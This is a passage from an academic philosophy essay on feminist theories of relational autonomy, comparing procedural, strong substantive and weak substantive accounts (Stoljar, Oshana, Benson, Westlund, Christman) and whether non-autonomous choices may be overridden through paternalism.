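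The endorsement condition requires the person to stand behind her preference. Some of the women told Luker that the risk had been worth it. Others were disappointed once they were pregnant, because events did not go as they had expected, but someone can regret how a risk turned out and still have fully endorsed taking it at the time. The self-knowledge condition requires her to understand her own motives, and the women could explain in detail what they had weighed. The last condition is that nothing inhibits her reflection, and the women were educated adults whom nobody had drugged or threatened.

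The evidence for self-knowledge is the weakest. The women gave their reasons to an interviewer after the event, and people are good at making their past choices sound more deliberate than they were. But a procedural theorist who rejected the women's explanations for this reason would have to doubt most people's accounts of most decisions just as much. The theorist could also say that the women's upbringing inhibited reflection, but she would then have to explain what is wrong with this upbringing without saying that the norms are bad, as Christman had to do with the student.

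### False norms and the inability to see through them

If the women's reasoning has no flaw, the fault must lie in their premises. Stoljar says that women who believe that motherhood makes them more worthy "accept something false". Because they have internalised the norm, they also "do not have the capacity to perceive it as false". She concludes that they lack normative competence, the ability to recognise and critically assess the norms that apply to one's choice. Rodríguez Apólito compares the dispute to one about rationality. Some philosophers will call a smoker rational if her preference for cigarettes over a longer life is consistent, while others will say that her reasons are bad.

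The idea of normative competence is older than Stoljar's article. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and adopts all his values. JoJo does what he wants and endorses wanting it. Wolf still thinks he is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. In his early work, Benson also required normative competence, but he measured it by the standards of people and institutions connected to the person, such as her family and workplace. Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this does not help with the student. If the people around her share the fashion industry's norms, she is competent at judging herself by those norms. Saying that she lacks competence requires a standard that does not depend on what her community accepts, and Stoljar supplies one by saying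 that the norms are false.

On Stoljar's account, the Deferential Wife is not autonomous, because she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She can agree with feminists that women are men's equals and still not notice that this casts doubt on her role. The student is not autonomous in wanting her beauty treatments if she thinks her worth depends on her looks, although she may be autonomous in nearly everything else. Christman and Friedman could not give verdicts this clear without talking to the two women.

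Stoljar's test gives a clear answer only if we know which norms are false. Few people today would defend the view that a childless woman is worth less than a mother, but hundreds of millions believe that sex before marriage is wrong. Suppose a patient refuses contraceptives for that reason. A devout nurse applying the test would conclude that she had chosen autonomously, and a secular nurse might conclude that she had not, even if they agreed completely about what had gone on in her mind. Stoljar can reply that one of the nurses is mistaken about morality. That may be so, but the nurses would still be applying the same test and treating the same patient differently.

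Stoljar's diagnosis also combines a claim about content, that the women act on a false norm, with a claim about ability, that they have lost the ability to see that it is false. The first can be true without the second, because a woman who acts on the norm about motherhood might be able to see that it is false but never have thought about it. Which of the two claims matters more becomes important when the theory faces objections.

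### Did the women accept the norms?

The women did not usually say that a woman's worth depends on having children. Stoljar infers that they implicitly accepted such norms from preferences that seem to make sense only if they did. Sperry (2013) argues in *Dupes of Patriarchy* that this inference is unsafe because the same preferences often have another explanation.

Suppose one of Luker's women hoped that a pregnancy would show her boyfriend that she was a "real woman". She may have believed that fertility makes a woman real, or she may have thought this was nonsense but known that he believed it and wanted to marry him. As Sperry points out, women in the 1960s had "powerful economic and social reasons to seek marriage", and they could not change the views of the men they might marry. Sperry calls the first kind of reasoning internal bargaining and the second external bargaining, in which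 the woman may understand the norm better than anyone else involved.

Some of the interviews fit neither description. Lee reports Sperry's example of a woman who stopped using contraceptives because being the one responsible for them kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry reads this as a protest against oppressive expectations. Other women's descriptions of themselves suggest only that they liked taking risks. Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to "deformed" desires, with different results for autonomy, and she argues that nobody can tell which applies without looking at how the particular woman decided.

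This is a serious problem for the second step of Stoljar's argument because it shows that she cannot treat Luker's subjects as a group. Anyone who works with real people would have to be at least as careful. A student who buys expensive make-up because she has noticed that well-groomed graduates get better jobs has not necessarily accepted the beauty norm, and telling her the norm is false would tell her nothing new. But as Lee notes, Sperry accepts that a modest number of the women may have lacked normative competence, and Stoljar needs only one genuine case to show that procedural conditions are insufficient.

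Sperry also concludes that the need to examine people's decision-making favours a procedural or weak substantive theory. This follows less easily, because a strong substantive theorist also has to examine a woman's thinking to find out whether she accepted the norm. Such a theorist can carry out the same careful interview as a procedural theorist and disagree only about what the answers mean.

### The macho husband

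Lee accepts much of Stoljar's description of the women but thinks it fits too many other people. She borrows Diana Meyers's example of an "unregenerate macho male", who beats his wife to remind her of her place and respects himself for doing so. He has learned from the people around him that this is how a man behaves, and he cannot see that it is cruel. He therefore accepts a false norm that he cannot recognize as false. On Stoljar's account, he is no more autonomous than a woman who takes a contraceptive risk because she thinks childbearing will make her worthier.

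Lee finds this implausible because the two are in different positions. If the woman uses contraceptives, people may conclude that she sleeps around, and she may find it harder to marry. If the man stops hitting his wife, his friends may think him soft. He would lose less by rejecting his norm than she would by rejecting hers, and society gives him power while restricting what she can do. Lee concludes that he is more autonomous than she is, and more liable to blame and punishment.

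A defender of Stoljar could accept that neither the man nor the woman is autonomous with respect to these norms. The man has more freedom and power than the woman, but this does not obviously make his ideas about manhood any more his own. Even if he is not autonomous, the police may stop him because he is hurting someone else, and this would not be paternalistic because they would not be acting for his own good. Lee considers holding him liable whatever his degree of autonomy, and she objects only that this would neglect the importance of his social role. But we can take account of his role when we decide what he deserves without building it into a definition of autonomy.

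Lee's example is more troubling when the people who might intervene share the false norm. According to Rodríguez Apólito, Luker thought that doctors and researchers were influenced by the same norms as the women, and that people of goodwill had helped to create oppressive conditions in this way. A doctor in 1972 who believed that every normal woman wants a baby would have failed Stoljar's test as clearly as his patient did. He would have been no better able than she was to decide which of her preferences to discount, and by Stoljar's own reasoning he could not have known this.

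### Self-rule and right-rule

The macho husband is an instance of a more general objection, which rests on the distinction between governing oneself and governing oneself correctly. Christman used this distinction against Benson's early theory, and Benson later used it against strong substantive theories. If a person is autonomous only when she has the right values, then autonomy just means being right. People who deliberate carefully but choose badly seem to be counterexamples.

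The objection applies most directly to the theories that Stoljar's encyclopedia entry classes as strong substantive. Some philosophers say the Deferential Wife's choice is not autonomous because she is morally mistaken about her equality with others. Susan Babbitt appeals instead to the wife's objective interests. She argues that the wife might still choose deference even if she had complete information, reasoned well and could vividly imagine every alternative, because she has come to see herself as inferior to men. In Babbitt's view, only a change in the wife's sense of who she is would lead her to choose what is good for her. If Babbitt is right, giving the wife information about her options will achieve very little. But it is hard to see how we could tell a woman who needs such a change from one who has understood everything and disagrees with us.

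Stoljar can avoid much of the objection by relying on her claim about ability. Benson observes that normatively competent people "can choose what is unreasonable or wrong", because they can recognise good norms without always following them. If autonomy requires only this ability, a woman who could recognise that the norm about motherhood is false may act on it autonomously. Stoljar would then have to give up the feminist intuition in its original form, since some preferences influenced by oppressive norms would be autonomous. We would also need a way to distinguish a woman who cannot see that a norm is false from one who merely has not seen it. Vasanti came to see her husband's violence as a violation of her rights, but it is unclear whether she had been able to see this all along or gained the ability later.

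Another reply restricts the theory to mistakes that oppression produces. In 2010, Sonya Charles built on Stoljar's argument to develop a strong substantive theory focused on internalised oppression. In her view, such theories rely on criteria outside the person's own point of view. A theorist who shares this focus can say that the careful wrongdoer is autonomous because his bad values do not result from his own subjection. The macho husband might be autonomous for the same reason, which would satisfy Lee.

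But if this is the answer, the falsity of a norm explains little. Suppose a girl's teachers use ridicule and fear to convince her that she is worth less than her brothers, and use the same methods to convince her that stealing is wrong. If the methods prevented her from making the first belief her own, they should have done the same to the second, even though it is true. Whether a belief is her own seems to depend on how the teachers treated her, which is already part of historical theories such as Christman's. The falsity of the first belief gives us a reason to help her reconsider it, whether or not it is her own.

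### Oshana on control over one's life

Stoljar agrees with procedural theorists that we should look for autonomy in a person's mind. Marina Oshana thinks we should also look at the person's situation. She defines autonomy as having "de facto power and authority over choices and actions significant to the direction" of one's life. She denies that commanding one's motives and being free to act on them is enough for autonomy.

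Oshana explains the demanding kind of control she has in mind with a distinction from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A learner driver turns right at a junction because she wants to, but her instructor has his own steering wheel and would have turned the car right even if she had tried to turn left. The learner has guidance control, because the car went right as a result of what she wanted and did, but she lacks regulative control, because she could not have made it go anywhere else. Oshana thinks autonomy requires regulative control over the important matters in one's life, a reasonable range of options, and the power to keep control if other people try to interfere.

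Her best-known example is a woman living in Afghanistan under the Taliban before 2001. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* quotes Oshana as saying that the woman has "embraced the role of subservience", which the woman believes the Quran requires of her. The role may suit her spiritual values or give her a sense of worth. She may not earn her own living, and she has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling. She must wear a burqa in public, and she may travel only with a male relative and with permission from a male relative or religious elder. If she breaks these rules, the punishment is swift and harsh. Oshana concludes that she is not autonomous, however sincerely she approves of her way of life.

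A medieval serf is in a similar position because the lord of the manor controls the routine aspects of his life. Oshana says the same of a monk whose superiors can compel him to obey, even if he joined the order freely and may leave it once a year. His annual choice gives him only the potential for autonomy. Christman thought that a chained door did not reduce his Tibetan monk's freedom, but for Oshana the chain is decisive. Similarly, she says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

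Oshana's account is neutral about the content of people's preferences, although it can look like a strong substantive theory because it denies autonomy to people in subservient roles. She gives the example of a newly released prisoner who can think and plan as well as most people, but who misses prison and wants to go back. He is autonomous because he now controls his own life, even though he wishes to be locked up again. If he goes back, he will lose his autonomy once he is locked up. A serf who longs for independence and has impeccable views about human equality is still not autonomous.

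Oshana's theory is nevertheless constitutively relational, because the power it requires consists partly in the person's relations with other people and institutions. Suppose the government repeals the laws on travel, work and custody overnight, and the woman's family and neighbours accept the change. She might become autonomous without changing her mind about anything. On Christman's theory, the repeal could contribute to her autonomy only causally, for example by letting her meet people who live differently. Oshana's theory therefore gives reformers a reason to change laws and wages even where the people affected are content, but much less reason to change anyone's beliefs.

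The demand for regulative control needs more defence than Oshana gives it. She argues that governing oneself must involve more than happening to do what one prefers. This is true, but the learner driver does more than that, because her own decision reliably made the car turn right. One could say that she governed her action and that the instructor limited her freedom. Oshana's stronger requirement is more convincing for a whole life than for one turn. Someone who never had an alternative on any question that mattered to her does not seem to be running her life, even if she has always been pleased with how it went.

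Meyers objects that some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish by defying oppressive rules. A woman who runs a secret school for girls under the Taliban seems to be a model of self-government. Oshana can reply that the woman has great strength of character but still cannot travel, earn a living or keep her children if her husband dies. The disagreement may be partly about words. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that "autonomy" covers three things: self-determination, which depends on a person's opportunities; self-governance, which depends on her skills and capacities; and self-authorisation, which depends on whether she regards herself as entitled to decide. The teacher has little self-determination but a great deal of self-governance and self-authorisation. On Mackenzie's distinction, Meyers and Oshana are both partly right, but it does not settle which kind of autonomy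 other people must respect when they consider overruling the teacher.

Oshana is also describing global autonomy. A serf may freely choose which saint to pray to or whether to forgive his brother, and these choices can be locally autonomous even though his life as a whole is not. If the woman in Afghanistan tells a visiting doctor that she does not want an operation, the doctor cannot determine from Oshana's verdict on her life whether this refusal is her own, and it would be a bad mistake to infer that none of her decisions counts. Critics have nevertheless argued that theories like Oshana's permit paternalism.

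### Freedom to act against the norm

In a 2014 chapter on adaptive preferences, Stoljar moved closer to Oshana by arguing that autonomy requires the freedom to act against oppressive norms. A woman can lack this freedom even if she sees that the norms are false, so the requirement goes beyond the normative competence that Stoljar emphasised in 2000.

This change gives Stoljar a better answer to Sperry. If one of Luker's women thought the fertility norm was nonsense but had to satisfy it to marry, and had to marry to live decently, she was not free to act against it. Whether she bargained internally or externally matters less. The change also affects the case of Lee's macho husband, who could act against his norm and face only a few jokes. But this answer implies that many clear-sighted people are not autonomous. The student who wears make-up only because employers expect it may be one of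 them, even though she understands her situation and has made a sensible decision.

Stoljar has also argued that oppressive stereotypes can restrict a person's psychological freedom even when she recognises them as false. An engineer may know that women are as good at mathematics as men and still spend every meeting checking herself for mistakes that her colleagues would blame on her sex. Rodríguez Apólito agrees that the engineer is less autonomous than someone who faces no such stereotype, but she thinks Stoljar undervalues what the engineer gains by knowing the stereotype is false. If she understands why she is anxious, she can begin to resist the anxiety, and people who resist stereotypes may eventually weaken them for others.

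Rodríguez Apólito therefore proposes different tests for different kinds of oppression, based on a distinction she develops from Michel Foucault. People under what she calls domination have almost no power to change their situation, and we should judge their autonomy by their circumstances, much as Oshana does. People under what she calls subjection are shaped by norms and stereotypes but still have some room to act, and an improved procedural test is more appropriate for them. The serf belongs in the first group and the student in the second. Most of Luker's women seem closer to the student, since they could have used contraceptives, although some would have damaged their reputation or lost a chance to marry by doing so.

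It is unclear how severe the penalty for defying a norm must be before a woman is no longer free to defy it. If a flogging takes away her freedom and a neighbour's mild disapproval does not, the loss of a marriage she needs to support herself lies somewhere in between. Lee's comparison of the consequences suggests treating this freedom as a matter of degree. That would describe the women's situations more accurately, but it would not give a doctor or an official the yes-or-no answer they need when deciding whether they must accept a particular woman's choice.

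## Benson's weak substantive account: a sense of one's own worth

Paul Benson thinks a woman can reason well, act on values she has examined, and still fail to govern herself because she no longer regards herself as someone who can answer for what she does. He developed this view between 1987 and 2005. His early articles are about "free agency", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as accounts of autonomy because he uses the term to mean agency that is a person's own.

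In 1987 and 1990, Benson based free agency on normative competence, because he thought free actions reveal who we are to people who may judge us by the relevant standards. A dinner guest who starts eating before grace shows her hosts much more about herself if she knows they say it than if she has never heard of it.

Benson saw that women face a problem if they take these standards from the people around them. If the prevailing standards trivialise women's experience, learning to apply them better makes a woman better at belittling herself. Free agency then looks like a "self-destructive goal". He suggested that women develop other standards together, for example in consciousness-raising groups. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a woman who has no such group.

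According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson also revised his account in 1994 because he wanted to keep autonomy separate from moral responsibility. A person seems to need normative competence before we can blame her, but whether her actions are her own is a different question. The cruelty of JoJo, the tyrant's son, may be his own even if he does not deserve full blame for it.

### The physician's wife

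Benson's main case in 1994 is a variation on the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband tricks his wife into believing that she is losing her mind so that she will not notice he is after something valuable hidden in her house. In Benson's version, the husband is a physician who sincerely believes that his wife is mentally unstable. She is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public, which his profession regards as signs of mental instability in a woman. He treats her as if she were crazy, and she trusts both him and the science behind him. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and no longer thinks she is competent to make decisions or explain them to anyone, although she can reason as well as before. In the retelling in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (Allen, 2008), she starts to avoid company because she feels unworthy to act in front of other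 people.

The case is hard for procedural theorists because the husband is honest. The wife in the film would disown her belief in her own madness as soon as she discovered the trick, so she fails Christman's first test. The wife in Benson's case has no deception to discover. A doctor she had good reason to trust gave her the accepted diagnosis, and she thinks any sensible person would have believed it. She did not resist the process, nobody drugged or threatened her, and her beliefs are consistent. She could also pass Christman's later test, because she may feel alienated from her temperament but not from her distrust of it, which she considers realistic. If she decides to refuse all invitations, and reaffirms the decision when she thinks it over, she also meets Friedman's threshold.

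Benson concludes that the wife has lost the sense that she is worthy to direct her own conduct, which none of these tests measures. She can still deliberate, but she does not trust the results or think herself entitled to act on them. She therefore fails his 1994 condition, which requires that sense of worth.

Allen replies for the procedural side that the wife would reject the process if someone told her that the diagnosis was wrong. He limits this test to misinformation that damages what he calls "primary self-esteem", the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. Without this limit, the test would also cover a man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast. He would rather have heard the truth too, but he is no less free. The forecast doesn't affect his primary self-esteem, whereas the diagnosis disables the wife's, and a person cannot deliberate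 usefully without it. Benson told Allen in correspondence that the wife keeps her deliberative skills and has merely stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen thinks that these skills are impaired if she dare not use them even to decide whom to see.

This reply saves the procedural test by bringing it close to Benson's. Christman allowed an autonomous person to have false beliefs, but Allen now has to make an exception for certain false beliefs about oneself because of their effect on a person's confidence. Allen and Benson still disagree mainly about whether a free person must be able to make others understand his choices. Allen imagines Friedrich, who decides that he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich cannot make anyone else understand his choice, but he can still judge it by his own ideals, and Allen thinks that is enough for freedom.

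Benson requires only that a person regard herself as competent to meet the demands she herself considers appropriate. A hermit like Friedrich can do that if he thinks his conduct is nobody else's business, so he is not a counterexample even if he does not satisfy his neighbours. If he instead thinks that their questions are fair and that he is unfit to answer them, he is much more like the physician's wife, and it is no longer obvious that he withdraws freely.

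### What makes the account substantive, and what makes it weak

"Self-worth" has a narrow meaning in Benson's theory. A person has the necessary sense of worth if she regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of demands she thinks others might appropriately make. She can dislike her face and regret most of her decisions and still have it. She loses it if she comes to think she is not the kind of person who can give reasons for what she does. Benson thinks shame can have this effect because it can confuse her and make her want to hide.

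In *Taking Ownership*, Benson (2005) gives the person a more active part. He argues that an intentional action belongs to her, in the way that makes her autonomous, when she claims the authority to speak for it. Many earlier theorists had said that an action is a person's own if it fits her identity, but this view is awkward for people with conflicted identities. Suppose the daughter of a close immigrant family moves away to study, and part of her always thinks of this as a betrayal. She may still be ready to say "I decided to go, and I can tell you why", and on Benson's later view that readiness matters more than inner harmony. Mackenzie and Poltera had adopted Christman's non-alienation test. In an exchange published as *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera* (Benson, Christman and colleagues, 2011), they write that Benson and Oshana have persuaded them that ambivalence,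 and sometimes alienation, can be consistent with autonomy.

Benson also sought a position between the procedural and strong substantive theories, whose dispute he describes in *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy* (2005). His account includes a value requirement, but it applies to the chooser's attitude toward herself.

Benson's account is substantive because it requires an autonomous person to regard herself as fit and worthy to speak for her actions. Someone who thinks she is not is therefore not autonomous, however carefully she reached that opinion. The account is weak because it places no direct limit on what she may prefer, value or choose. She can choose a life of obedience and still regard herself as worthy to speak for that choice. Nor does she have to believe in equality, as Benson says his account leaves "plenty of room for non-liberal views of self-worth".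 A duchess meets the condition if she thinks that her birth entitles her to decide things and that her maid's birth does not, but the maid may fail to meet it if she agrees. Benson adds that, unlike strong substantive theorists, he allows people to be autonomous within relationships that are far from ideal.

Other philosophers require similar attitudes. Trudy Govier writes about victims of rape and incest who blamed themselves and lost faith in their own judgement, and she argues that nobody can rely on her own reflection without some self-trust. Carolyn McLeod describes Anna, who had a miscarriage at six weeks. People often tell women who miscarry this early that it was "a blessing in disguise". Because others did not sympathise with Anna's grief, she came to feel incompetent to express her feelings. McLeod requires self-trust to be justified, so a person who overrates her competence can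 fail to meet the requirement. Benson does not require this, so on his account such a person may be perfectly autonomous.

The Deferential Wife is a borderline case. Her upbringing may have lowered her sense of worth without her noticing, and if she does not think of herself as the author of what she does, she is not autonomous on Benson's account. But she is proud of playing her role well, and she discusses it with feminists without seeming to doubt her right to speak. As Andrea Westlund says in her contribution to the exchange, the wife has self-worth in one sense but lacks it in another, because she ranks her own interests second.

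### Westlund's answerability and Benson's doubt

Westlund relies less on a person's opinion of herself. On her account, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to "external critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide her actions. The critics may be real or imagined. Westlund describes two religious women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to take up other people's objections and respond to them, even if they never convince her, so only she is autonomous.

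Westlund calls the extreme case "deep" deference. Any reason a deeply deferential wife has for deferring to her husband is itself deferential. If a friend asks why she gave up her job, she repeats her husband's reasons, and if the friend objects to them, she treats the objection as her husband's to answer. Westlund thinks anyone listening would want to say, "That's so-and-so speaking, not you!"

Westlund calls her condition formal because a person can be answerable for any commitment. Benson agrees with much of her account but doubts that it can stay neutral. Holding oneself answerable in a real situation means applying an expectation to oneself, and people disagree about when anyone owes an explanation. Westlund says that we need not justify everything to everyone on demand, so she needs some standard for which challenges are legitimate. Benson also points out that a person is unlikely to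 hold herself answerable unless she already thinks she is competent and worthy to reply. He concludes that Westlund's formal condition presupposes the attitudes that make his own account substantive.

Westlund replies that an autonomous person does not need to believe any of this, as long as she holds herself answerable. Similarly, a theorist who requires people to endorse their desires on reflection does not require them to endorse that requirement. This shows that a woman can be autonomous on Westlund's account without accepting the theory, but not that the disposition is free of values, because a person who has it treats some criticism as deserving an answer. Westlund concedes part of this point. She says that severe self-doubt would undermine autonomy on almost any formal account, which makes her question whether formal and weak substantive theories are strongly distinct. For anyone worried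 about paternalism, the more important distinction is between both of these and strong substantive theories, since neither Benson nor Westlund would let an onlooker conclude that a woman lacks autonomy just from what she has chosen.

In the same exchange, Christman asks whether answerability has to involve other people. If a person answers critics to check that she has good reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. Westlund says that the deeply deferential wife may be good at examining objections and constructing arguments. Her difficulty is that she never feels she owes anyone an answer of her own.

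Stoljar raises the more practical problem that girls who receive no education may never face the challenges through which people learn to answer for themselves. A condition that sounds modest may therefore be hard for the most oppressed women to meet. Westlund answers that a woman who would respond to criticism differs from one who would not, even if nobody ever criticises either of them. That is probably true, but an observer must guess how an unchallenged woman would respond. Someone who dislikes her way of life may guess unfairly, as Quante warned about Christman's hypothetical test.

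### The confident defender of her own subordination

Stoljar's objection to Benson starts from the student, who believes that beauty norms rightly apply to her and regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct by those norms. If a friend asks why she spent the afternoon at a salon, she can explain exactly what was wrong with her hair. She may even be buying the treatments to improve her sense of worth. More generally, people who have wholly embraced an oppressive norm often defend it very confidently. The objection is embarrassing for Benson because he introduced the student in 1991 to show that Christman's test was too easy to pass.

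Benson can say that the verdict depends on how far her shame about her looks has spread. If it has convinced her that she has no business speaking in class or turning down an invitation, she is losing the standing he cares about. If it affects only how she feels about her looks, and she speaks for herself about everything else and about make-up too, she meets his condition. He could add that the condition is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, and look for some other fault. But if he found it in her reasoning, he would be returning to the procedural theories he rejected, and if he found it in her norms, he would be adopting Stoljar's theory.

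Benson's most consistent reply is to accept that the confident defender may govern herself. A woman who believes that girls should not go to university, and can say why, may be wrong and still have done her own thinking. Benson has always distinguished governing oneself from governing oneself correctly, and he can criticise her norm as false and harmful without denying that she holds it autonomously. But he then has to withdraw, or at least soften, what he said about the student in 1991.

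James Rocha, another contributor to the exchange, finds this kind of result strange. His example is Clayton Bigsby, a character played by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who does not know that he is black and has written many books defending his views. Rocha supposes that Bigsby could go on defending them even after learning the truth. It seems odd to say that a man is in control of his life when his own values imply that he is worth less than other people.

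Westlund denies that Bigsby is autonomous, because he cannot entertain the possibility that he is mistaken. She thinks that answering critics takes some humility, and that too much confidence can undermine autonomy just as too little can. Benson's condition rules out only too little. Westlund's view therefore handles some confident defenders of oppression better, but it also implies that many other people lack autonomy. Few of us could seriously entertain the possibility that slavery is acceptable, and we do not seem less autonomous for that. She could say that we are at least willing to hear the argument and reply to it, but then Bigsby might also count as autonomous, since he has written so many books.

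### Irina and the aid worker

The physician in Benson's story could accurately describe his wife as helpless and cite this as evidence for his diagnosis, but he would have caused her helplessness. Christman argues in his 2014 article on paternalism that anyone who assesses a vulnerable person's autonomy can have this effect.

Christman's example is Irina, a traumatised young woman who has just escaped forced prostitution in a foreign country. An aid worker is helping her decide what to do next. The worker could get her into a programme that would let her stay, or could hand her over to the immigration authorities. Irina shows signs that she may return to the brothel. Christman supposes that she has no addiction or trauma serious enough to stop her thinking through her options, but that returning would expose her to violence, drugs and severe health risks. May the worker stop her without her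 consent?

On the standard liberal approach, the worker first finds out whether Irina is competent and whether her values are her own, and then decides how to act. If Irina is autonomous, the worker should look for indirect measures, such as having her pimp arrested, rather than restrain her. If she is not, the worker may have permission to intervene for her good. This approach assumes that the worker can assess Irina's autonomy without changing it.

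Christman thinks that assumption is false. Irina has spent months or years among people who treated her decisions as worthless, and she needs some trust in her own judgement to weigh her options. If the worker is dismissive or condescending, Irina may lose what trust she has left. The worker then finds that she is not autonomous, and on the standard approach this finding removes the main obstacle to overruling her. A worker who despises Irina could therefore gain permission to overrule her that a more respectful colleague would not have had.

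The worker can do similar damage by leaving Irina alone. The usual rule against paternalism forbids certain kinds of interference, and a polite official who hands her some leaflets and closes the file has not interfered. But if Irina needs someone to think with, his distance may leave her unable to settle on a plan she can accept as her own. Christman draws here on Jodi Halpern's work on empathy in medicine. Halpern argues that severe suffering can destroy a patient's expectation that she can achieve any of her goals, and that doctors who merely refrain from interfering can therefore do harm.

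This is why the difference between respecting autonomy and valuing it matters in practice. A worker who only respects autonomy asks whether Irina has it and, if she does, does not interfere. A worker who also values it has to act before that question is settled, by asking Irina what she wants and how her plans fit with the life she had before, taking her replies seriously, and helping her find people who will go on treating her as someone who decides for herself. Christman calls this "cooperative reflection" and thinks the worker is obliged to take part in it. He does not say exactly when the obligation ends, except that a support system outside the clinic should eventually take over.

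### Recognition, and a sense of recognition

Christman denies that anyone surrounded by contempt must lack autonomy, which might seem to follow if Irina's autonomy depends on how others treat her. His example is a runaway slave in the American South before the Civil War. Almost everyone she meets regards her as subhuman, yet she shows enormous courage and determination in making her way to freedom. According to Christman, she carries with her the recognition of a community that is no longer around her, made up of fellow slaves and others who saw her as a person. She needs only a sense of recognition, which she can have even while the people around her refuse to recognize her.

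Benson's condition has much the same result, because it concerns how a person regards herself, not how others regard her. His theory counts as constitutively relational, but his definition of autonomy does not include anyone's actual respect. In that sense, the physician's treatment of his wife is a cause of her loss of autonomy. A more stubborn woman with the same husband might have kept her confidence and remained autonomous.

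If a worker's recognition were itself part of autonomy, a sneering official could make Irina non-autonomous even if she thought he was an idiot and ignored him. Christman sometimes writes as though this were so, and says that the worker's actions have a "constitutive role". But his considered, more cautious view is that most people happen to need recognition in order to be competent, and that how much they need varies with the person and the context. On that view, the worker cannot infer from Irina's history of abuse that she lacks autonomy. The worker has to find out what the abuse has done to Irina in particular, and Christman says that many women who have been abused have highly developed ways of surviving and defending themselves.

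Meyers (2014), in *Feminism and Sex Trafficking*, goes further, arguing that trafficked people's choices can sometimes be autonomous. She notes that liberal feminists see good reasons why some women hide from their rescuers, and she wants affected women to run the organisations that help them. Such organisations would be less likely to treat disagreement as a symptom. For example, a former sex worker on the staff might know that a woman who wants to go back is worried about a debt or a friend she left behind.

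A worker instructed to value autonomy may think she is helping Irina to reflect when she is only talking until Irina gives in. Christman tells workers to keep their own opinion of selling sex separate from the support Irina needs to make up her mind, and he maintains the liberal rule that disagreeing with her values does not justify paternalism. Keeping the two separate will be difficult for a worker who also controls Irina's place in the programme, since Irina has a strong reason to agree with her. The worker would learn more about what Irina wants if Irina knew that she could say no and keep her place.

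## Whether a non-autonomous choice may be overridden

Suppose the aid worker gives Irina all the support Christman asks for, still concludes that Irina is not deciding for herself, and so keeps her from the brothel by force. Critics of relational autonomy fear that the same reasoning would apply to many oppressed people who are in much less danger than Irina. Their objection has five steps:

1. Autonomy is what protects a person from hard paternalism.
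2. The account in question counts many oppressed people as non-autonomous.
3. On that account, therefore, these people have no protection from hard paternalism.
4. Competent adults ought to have this protection, whether or not they are oppressed.
5. The account is therefore mistaken.

Most liberals accept the first premise in some form. As Daventry points out, Christman wants autonomy to be the characteristic that "places limits on paternalistic interferences or manipulative dealings". But the premise can mean either that autonomy is enough to protect a person from interference or that only autonomy can protect her. Similarly, a ticket is enough to admit someone to a theatre, but ushers may enter without one. The third step follows only if the premise has the second meaning.

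Autonomy is probably not the only thing that protects people from interference. A nine-year-old is not yet autonomous, but a stranger on a train may not take away her comic and hand her a better book. She is enjoying the comic, he is not her parent, and he may be wrong about the book. To show that someone may override a non-autonomous choice, we also need to know whether interfering would do the person any good, what she would lose, and who is proposing to interfere.

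The same step arises in medical ethics. According to *First among equals*, some philosophers think that certain adaptive preferences reflect a patient's social context and not her true self, so a doctor who refuses to act on them does not violate her autonomy. The article replies that these preferences are very hard to distinguish from normal ones in a principled way, especially in a way clinicians could use. Even a doctor who could distinguish them might be able to say only that he does not violate a patient's autonomy when he refuses to perform cosmetic surgery. If he operates on a patient who has said no, he also cuts into her body against her will, which requires a much stronger justification than a theory about where her preferences came from.

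The objection remains important because people do infer that a choice may be overruled if it is not autonomous. It also matters because, if autonomy does not protect a competent adult from well-meant interference, it is not obvious what does.

### Holroyd's argument

Jules Holroyd argues in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* that no constitutively relational theory can identify the people who should have this protection. She thinks this is true whatever social conditions the theory requires, such as having other careers open to one or neighbours who treat one as an equal.

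Holroyd starts from a case in which two people reason equally well and one overrides the other purely for the other's good. Suppose a woman has decided to enter a convent abroad, and her sister, who thinks convent life is a waste, hides her passport. The woman knows the relevant facts and would not change her mind if she thought for longer. Most people would say the sister has failed to respect the woman's autonomy. On Holroyd's view, this is because the woman can think and choose as well as her sister, who has nevertheless put her own judgement in place of the woman's.

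Now suppose the woman lives in a country that bars women from most jobs, and her sister has emigrated to a freer one. The woman reasons just as well as before, and hiding her passport is no more acceptable. But if autonomy requires a range of opportunities that she lacks, she is not autonomous, and a relational theorist can no longer say that her sister violated her autonomy by hiding the passport.

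Christman also objects to constitutively relational theories, but only because he thinks they covertly include values. A theorist could avoid his objection by choosing a neutral relation, such as having someone to exchange reasons with. Holroyd's objection would still apply, because a woman with nobody to talk to may also reason well. Adding protection from paternalism to the list of required relations would not help either, because an official who bullied a woman would then end her autonomy by doing so, and could point out that he had not overridden an autonomous choice.

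Oshana answers that a person can lack autonomy and still have a right to make her own decisions. As Daventry explains, Oshana distinguishes personal autonomy from political autonomy, which concerns a person's status in relation to the state and other public authorities. The woman bound for the convent might lack real control over her life but still have this status. Holroyd replies that autonomy should also explain why we respect people's decisions and give them a say in politics. If something else explains this, autonomy in Oshana's sense is just one of many good things in a life, and it loses most of the importance that made feminists want to keep the concept.

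Holroyd is right about this drawback, but Oshana could accept it. Real control over one's life is worth having and naming, even if it is not the source of anyone's right to be left alone. Holroyd does show that we cannot also use Oshana's concept to decide whom to protect from hard paternalism. We should not define the status that gives people this protection, whatever we call it, by social conditions that oppressed people lack.

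### Khader's three charges

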